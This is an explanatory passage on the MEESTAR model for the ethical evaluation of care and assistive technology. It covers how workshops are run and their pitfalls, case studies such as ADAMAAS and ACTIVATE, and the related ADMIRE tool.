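Hacker and colleagues had already limited their ratings to a defined period, and Manzeschke and colleagues adopted the limit. They illustrate the need for it with "tipping points", at which a helpful arrangement turns into a burden. The term alludes to puzzle pictures in which a viewer can see only one of two images at a time. Manzeschke and colleagues are more concerned with how one arrangement changes over time than with the familiar point that all technology has two sides.

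Several of the study's examples start with a benefit that can later cause harm. The relief that lets a woman stay at home this year may later erode the skills she needs to do so. An offer to take part in social life can become an expectation that she must, at an age when many people want to do less, and care can become what the study calls a "caring siege". A system that monitors her pulse or blood pressure can start to discipline her if it treats every departure from "normal" threshold values as a fault, whatever her health and habits.

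An arrangement can also become more ethically sensitive even if the device stays the same. Ideally, people should get to know an assistive system early, while they can still learn how it works and give informed consent. But at that point they often have no medical need that an insurer would recognize, so they may buy it privately as a convenience. Once they depend on it, who should pay becomes a much more serious question, and an earlier rating of stage II for justice may no longer be adequate.

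A date for the next review is useful, but a tipping point may come before then, so a group can also note which changes would invalidate a rating. For the woman with the fall sensor, it might write that the stage II rating for self-determination holds only as long as she can explain what the off switch does.

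## Running a MEESTAR workshop and using its results

The worth of a MEESTAR rating depends partly on who took part in the workshop and how they worked. Manzeschke describes the procedure in a chapter of Maring's *Vom Praktisch-Werden der Ethik in interdisziplinärer Sicht* (2015). His workshops last two days. From October 2012, Germany's research ministry recommended the workshops to projects in one of its care programmes and provided extra money to hold them. By 2015 there had been about twenty.

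A smaller example comes from Berlin. Jankowski, Gallinger and colleagues, in *Patientenmonitoring zur Dekubitusprophylaxe*, discuss a monitoring system meant to prevent pressure sores. Thirteen people evaluated it at the Technical University. Grüber and Loevskaya reprint the description of this workshop as one of the most precise they found. Taken together, the two accounts give the following order:

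1. The moderator presents the model and the scenario.
2. The participants split into three groups, one for each perspective.
3. Each group looks for ethical problems, assigns them to dimensions and writes them on cards.
4. The group gives each problem a stage.
5. All the groups put their cards on one board and compare them.
6. Everyone sorts the cards into clusters and decides what the project will do about them.

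### Whom to invite and who should lead

Manzeschke wants the participants to cover the project partners' full range of expertise and to include decision-makers. He argues that a team feels much more obliged to deal with problems it has recognized itself.

Organisers who follow only this advice can easily leave out the people who will live with the system. The participants in Berlin were two project leaders, five researchers, three students and three people with an interest in the project. One of those three may have been a nurse or a relative, but nobody attended expressly as a patient.

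Getting patients to attend a workshop can be difficult. Three hours were too much for some older people in the shower-robot study, and two days would be worse. A project could instead collect patients' views beforehand and have someone present them at the workshop. The questions could follow the relevant MEESTAR categories, as did the guide that Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute, used to study what nursing-home residents thought of optical sensors for preventing falls.

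Strenge and Schack also gave their participants printed "personas", descriptions of fictional people who each represent a group of users or others affected. They derived the personas from survey data for two of their three settings. For the third, they relied on their own observations and assumptions, and a partner organization's human resources department checked the personas. Personas help a group think about a specific person. But a persona can't contradict the group as a real person could, and a human resources department may see staff differently from how staff see themselves.

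Manzeschke and his co-authors originally wanted developers and users to be able to apply the model without outside help. In the workshops he describes, however, an ethicist from outside the project moderates. The moderator explains the basics, structures the discussion and has to raise problems the team has missed. Manzeschke says a team might miss problems because of blind spots, resistance, a wish for harmony or ignorance.

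An ethicist who belongs to the project knows the technology better than an outsider and can follow up on the results. Manzeschke sees a danger that ethicists in this position will lose their critical distance, especially as research grants pay for much of their work. Grüber and Loevskaya also review IDA, an instrument whose developers advise against an outside moderator and suggest that participants take turns moderating. For a first MEESTAR workshop, an outsider is probably the better choice, because taking turns doesn't help if all the participants overlook the same issues. Someone inside the project still has to be responsible for following up on the results.

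### How detailed the scenario should be

A group can work from a written description, sketches, a mock-up or a prototype. Strenge and Schack recommend starting with an early version and repeating the assessment as the team learns more, even though the early ratings will be less reliable.

If the scenario for the fall sensor describes the recipient of the alarm only as "a contact person", one participant may imagine the woman's daughter and another a call centre, and they will disagree without knowing why. The scenario has to specify who receives the alarm, at least provisionally, but it can omit details that don't affect the ethical assessment, such as the colour of the app.

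### From cards to a map of problems

The individual group starts with the person who will use the system. Manzeschke also recommends imagining the situation of relatives, professional carers, neighbours and the family doctor, though his workshops have concentrated on users for lack of time. The organizational group usually starts with the organization offering the system and asks what that organization owes the others involved. The societal group imagines that the system is used everywhere and that it sets the standard for what counts as help. The group also considers which other products people could connect to the system.

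A good card describes a conflict between two values, or between what people recognize as right and an interest that stands in the way. A group can also write down something whose moral status is unclear. The Berlin groups wrote keywords, which is quick, but a card with only "privacy" on it will be hard to interpret a month later. A sentence such as "The daughter can see when her mother goes to the toilet, and the mother has forgotten this" gives the developers a specific problem to work on.

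The board has a column for each dimension and a row for each stage, and the colour of a card shows its perspective. A card can belong to several dimensions. Once all the cards are up, participants can see which problems appear in several columns and where two perspectives lead to different stages. An empty column may mean that there is no problem or that nobody looked for one, so the moderator should ask about it before the group moves on.

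Manzeschke reports that participants judge their own projects quite critically. He has led such workshops himself, so his impression is informed but not independent.

After clustering the cards, the participants select the problems that the project partners can handle with their own skills, time and money, then work out and agree on measures that are as concrete as possible. They just mark the rest, such as a problem that only a new law could solve. Manzeschke concedes that there was no established procedure for passing these problems on, and that nobody was systematically using the findings from separate projects.

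The filter makes sense for planning, but it can remove the most serious findings. If the societal group has assigned stage IV to a problem that nobody in the project can solve, that is a reason to reconsider the system. The group should keep the rejected cards with their ratings and note who would have to act on each one. For each measure it adopts, it should name a person responsible and set a date.

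### How often to repeat the workshop

Strenge and Schack's project, ADAMAAS, developed smart glasses that help people, many of them elderly or disabled, with everyday activities, education and work. The team held five half-day workshops over the project's three years, with an average of nine to ten participants. After the third workshop, the list of relevant problems was reasonably stable.

Five half-days are only slightly longer than one of Manzeschke's workshops, but spreading the time out allows the later sessions to deal with features that nobody had thought of at the first. The figure of three sessions comes from a single project, so it is not a general rule. A list may also stop growing because the participants are alike and keep asking similar questions. Before a team concludes that it has found everything important, it could invite new participants and see whether they add anything.

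### Carrying the results into the design

Programmers can't tell from a list of rated problems what to do next. Strenge and Schack consider this a limitation of MEESTAR and address it with "worth maps", which they took from the design theorist Gilbert Cockton. A worth map is a diagram that connects a system's components to its features, the features to qualities such as ease of use, and the qualities to "worth", meaning the benefits that motivate people to use the system.

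Strenge and Schack add a bottom row for the ethical problems found with MEESTAR. The workshop participants meet again to work out which components and features each problem concerns, and draw the connections as arrows. A solid arrow means that one element makes another possible, and a dashed arrow means that one element prevents another.

Part of the ADAMAAS map concerns the storage of data about users, which the glasses need in order to adapt to each person. Suppose, with invented details, that a team has to choose between storing the data on the glasses and storing it in the cloud. On the map, both options lead to the benefit that a worker needs less help, because the glasses can remember which steps she finds difficult. Cloud storage also has an arrow to the problem "her employer could see how slowly she works". Local storage avoids most of this risk, but she loses her settings if she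 breaks the glasses. The map shows that the team can have the main benefit without the ethical problem, but the team still has to judge how much the lost settings matter.

In Strenge and Schack's process, the team updates the map after every round of development, and the customer uses it to choose the next features. Ethical problems therefore come up again whenever someone sets priorities. Critical problems should not get into the product, and the team defines a measurement for the others. For instance, if users might depend on an assistance system instead of learning a task, the team can regularly compare how well they perform the task with and without the system.

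Strenge and Schack report promising results and satisfied stakeholders, but they designed the process themselves and had used it only in ADAMAAS. In *MATE Robots Simplifying My Work*, Villani, Sabattini and colleagues (2018) combined MEESTAR with legal rules and the social needs of vulnerable workers to derive design requirements for factory machines that adapt to their operators.

### Ventilated patients in intensive care

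Patients on a ventilator cannot speak because of the tube in their throat. The German project ACTIVATE developed a system to help them communicate while doctors and nurses wean them off the machine. A patient turns a ball-shaped device in her hand to move through a menu. If she selects "pain", for example, the nurse receives a message on a smartphone.

Such patients can hardly attend a workshop, so the team did much of the work beforehand. In the first six months it reviewed existing research, observed two intensive care wards, and interviewed 16 patients who had just come off a ventilator, 16 relatives and six doctors. It also held three focus groups with 26 nurses, a physiotherapist and a chaplain. The researchers used this material to draw up a preliminary list of ethical, legal and social implications, grouped by MEESTAR's dimensions.

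The workshop took place about eleven months into the project. The team and its advisory board, which included patient representatives, discussed the list in a "World Café", a format in which small groups move from table to table. They took their questions from MEESTAR and from the "Socratic approach", a collection of more than 30 moral questions for assessing health technology. The researchers then revised the list and sent it to all participants, including the developers. They checked it again in later focus groups, when they had more detailed scenarios to show.

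The concerns were specific to intensive care. Nurses might rely on the device and observe patients less closely. Emergency patients can't agree in advance to using it. Both patients and staff worried that it might replace conversation with a nurse.

Nobody raised a current problem of justice, because the hospital would make the system available to every patient who needed it. But the team had sorted its findings into those about patients and those about staff, instead of using MEESTAR's three perspectives. A group assigned to the societal perspective might have asked about hospitals that cannot afford the system.

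The workshop clearly changed the list, but its effect on the device is harder to establish. The team reports that developers took the concerns into account but doesn't name a feature they changed as a result. According to the University of Lübeck, the system still needed testing in everyday intensive care before anyone could recommend it for safe use.

### How workshops go wrong

Grüber and Loevskaya found that publications rarely explain how a MEESTAR workshop proceeded or how long it took. This makes many of the other faults hard to detect. If a report gives the stages assigned but doesn't say who took part, a reader can't tell whether a "harmless" rating came from patients or from the people who built the system.

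They suspect that patients and relatives are under-represented in ethical discussions of technology generally, not only in those that use MEESTAR. Project teams also tend to assume that patients want the same things as their nurses or families. One sign of this is a card that is meant to be about the user but describes a relative's worry, such as "she might go out without telling anyone".

The technology usually exists before the workshop, and the group's choice of measures is likely to reflect this. If the group proposes leaflets, consent forms and training but no change to the device, it has probably met too late. If participants find the vocabulary difficult, their cards may only repeat the name of a dimension, or the column for self-understanding may stay empty because nobody knew what to put there.

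Expected benefits can influence a discussion even though MEESTAR does not include them. Based on their work in a Berlin project on care technology, Grüber and Loevskaya suspect that people find it harder to accept ethical restrictions on a system they expect to be very useful. They recommend being open about this.

Researchers who have used MEESTAR generally say that it achieved their aims. In one project on robots that help hospital patients start moving again, participants gained an early overview of possible ethical problems and learned to keep track of them as the work went on. Manzeschke says that, according to feedback from his workshops, practising a shared ethical view can bring a project team closer.

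These gains are plausible. They matter because a team that has learned to talk about such problems may recognize one that nobody predicted in a workshop. But the people reporting the gains had chosen the method and often had a project to defend. Unsuccessful workshops may also have gone unpublished. Grüber and Loevskaya had an interest too, since they were reviewing existing instruments to develop a new one. Their institute later published FreTiP, a collection of questions by Grüber, Loevskaya and Ossino (2023), under the same grant.

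Cohesion can also be a disadvantage, because Manzeschke lists a wish for harmony among the reasons teams overlook problems. He acknowledges that this kind of ethics can come to be seen as a fig leaf for winning public acceptance, but he thinks ethicists who stay away from practice will achieve very little. Checking after six months which of the agreed measures anyone has carried out would be a better test of the workshop than the participants' satisfaction.

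### Assumptions nobody writes on a card

Participants may also share assumptions they don't notice. An engineer who thinks of old people mainly as forgetful will design reminders, and may never ask whether anyone wants them. In May 2025, Manzeschke and colleagues presented ADMIRE, a separate tool for examining such unspoken ideas about people and machines. They argue that research on the ethical, legal and social aspects of technology often concentrates on explicit knowledge, such as laws and survey results, and underestimates these ideas. A system can fail if its developers and users hold different unspoken ideas.

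In a guided workshop, developers and system designers describe the relationship they expect between a person and a machine. They then work through a specific use of the machine, often with a type of diagram familiar to software engineers, and ask what roles, abilities, weaknesses and needs they have assigned to the person and to the machine. They infer the norms and values behind the design from their answers.

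MEESTAR workshops start from the participants' moral intuitions. ADMIRE could help a team find out where some of those intuitions come from, so it would make sense to use it before the workshop. ADMIRE also treats users' unspoken ideas as relevant to whether a system succeeds. But with only developers and designers taking part, users' ideas enter the discussion as other people imagine them, so a team that adopts ADMIRE would still have to ask the users themselves. Manzeschke and colleagues had tried the tool in only a few workshops.
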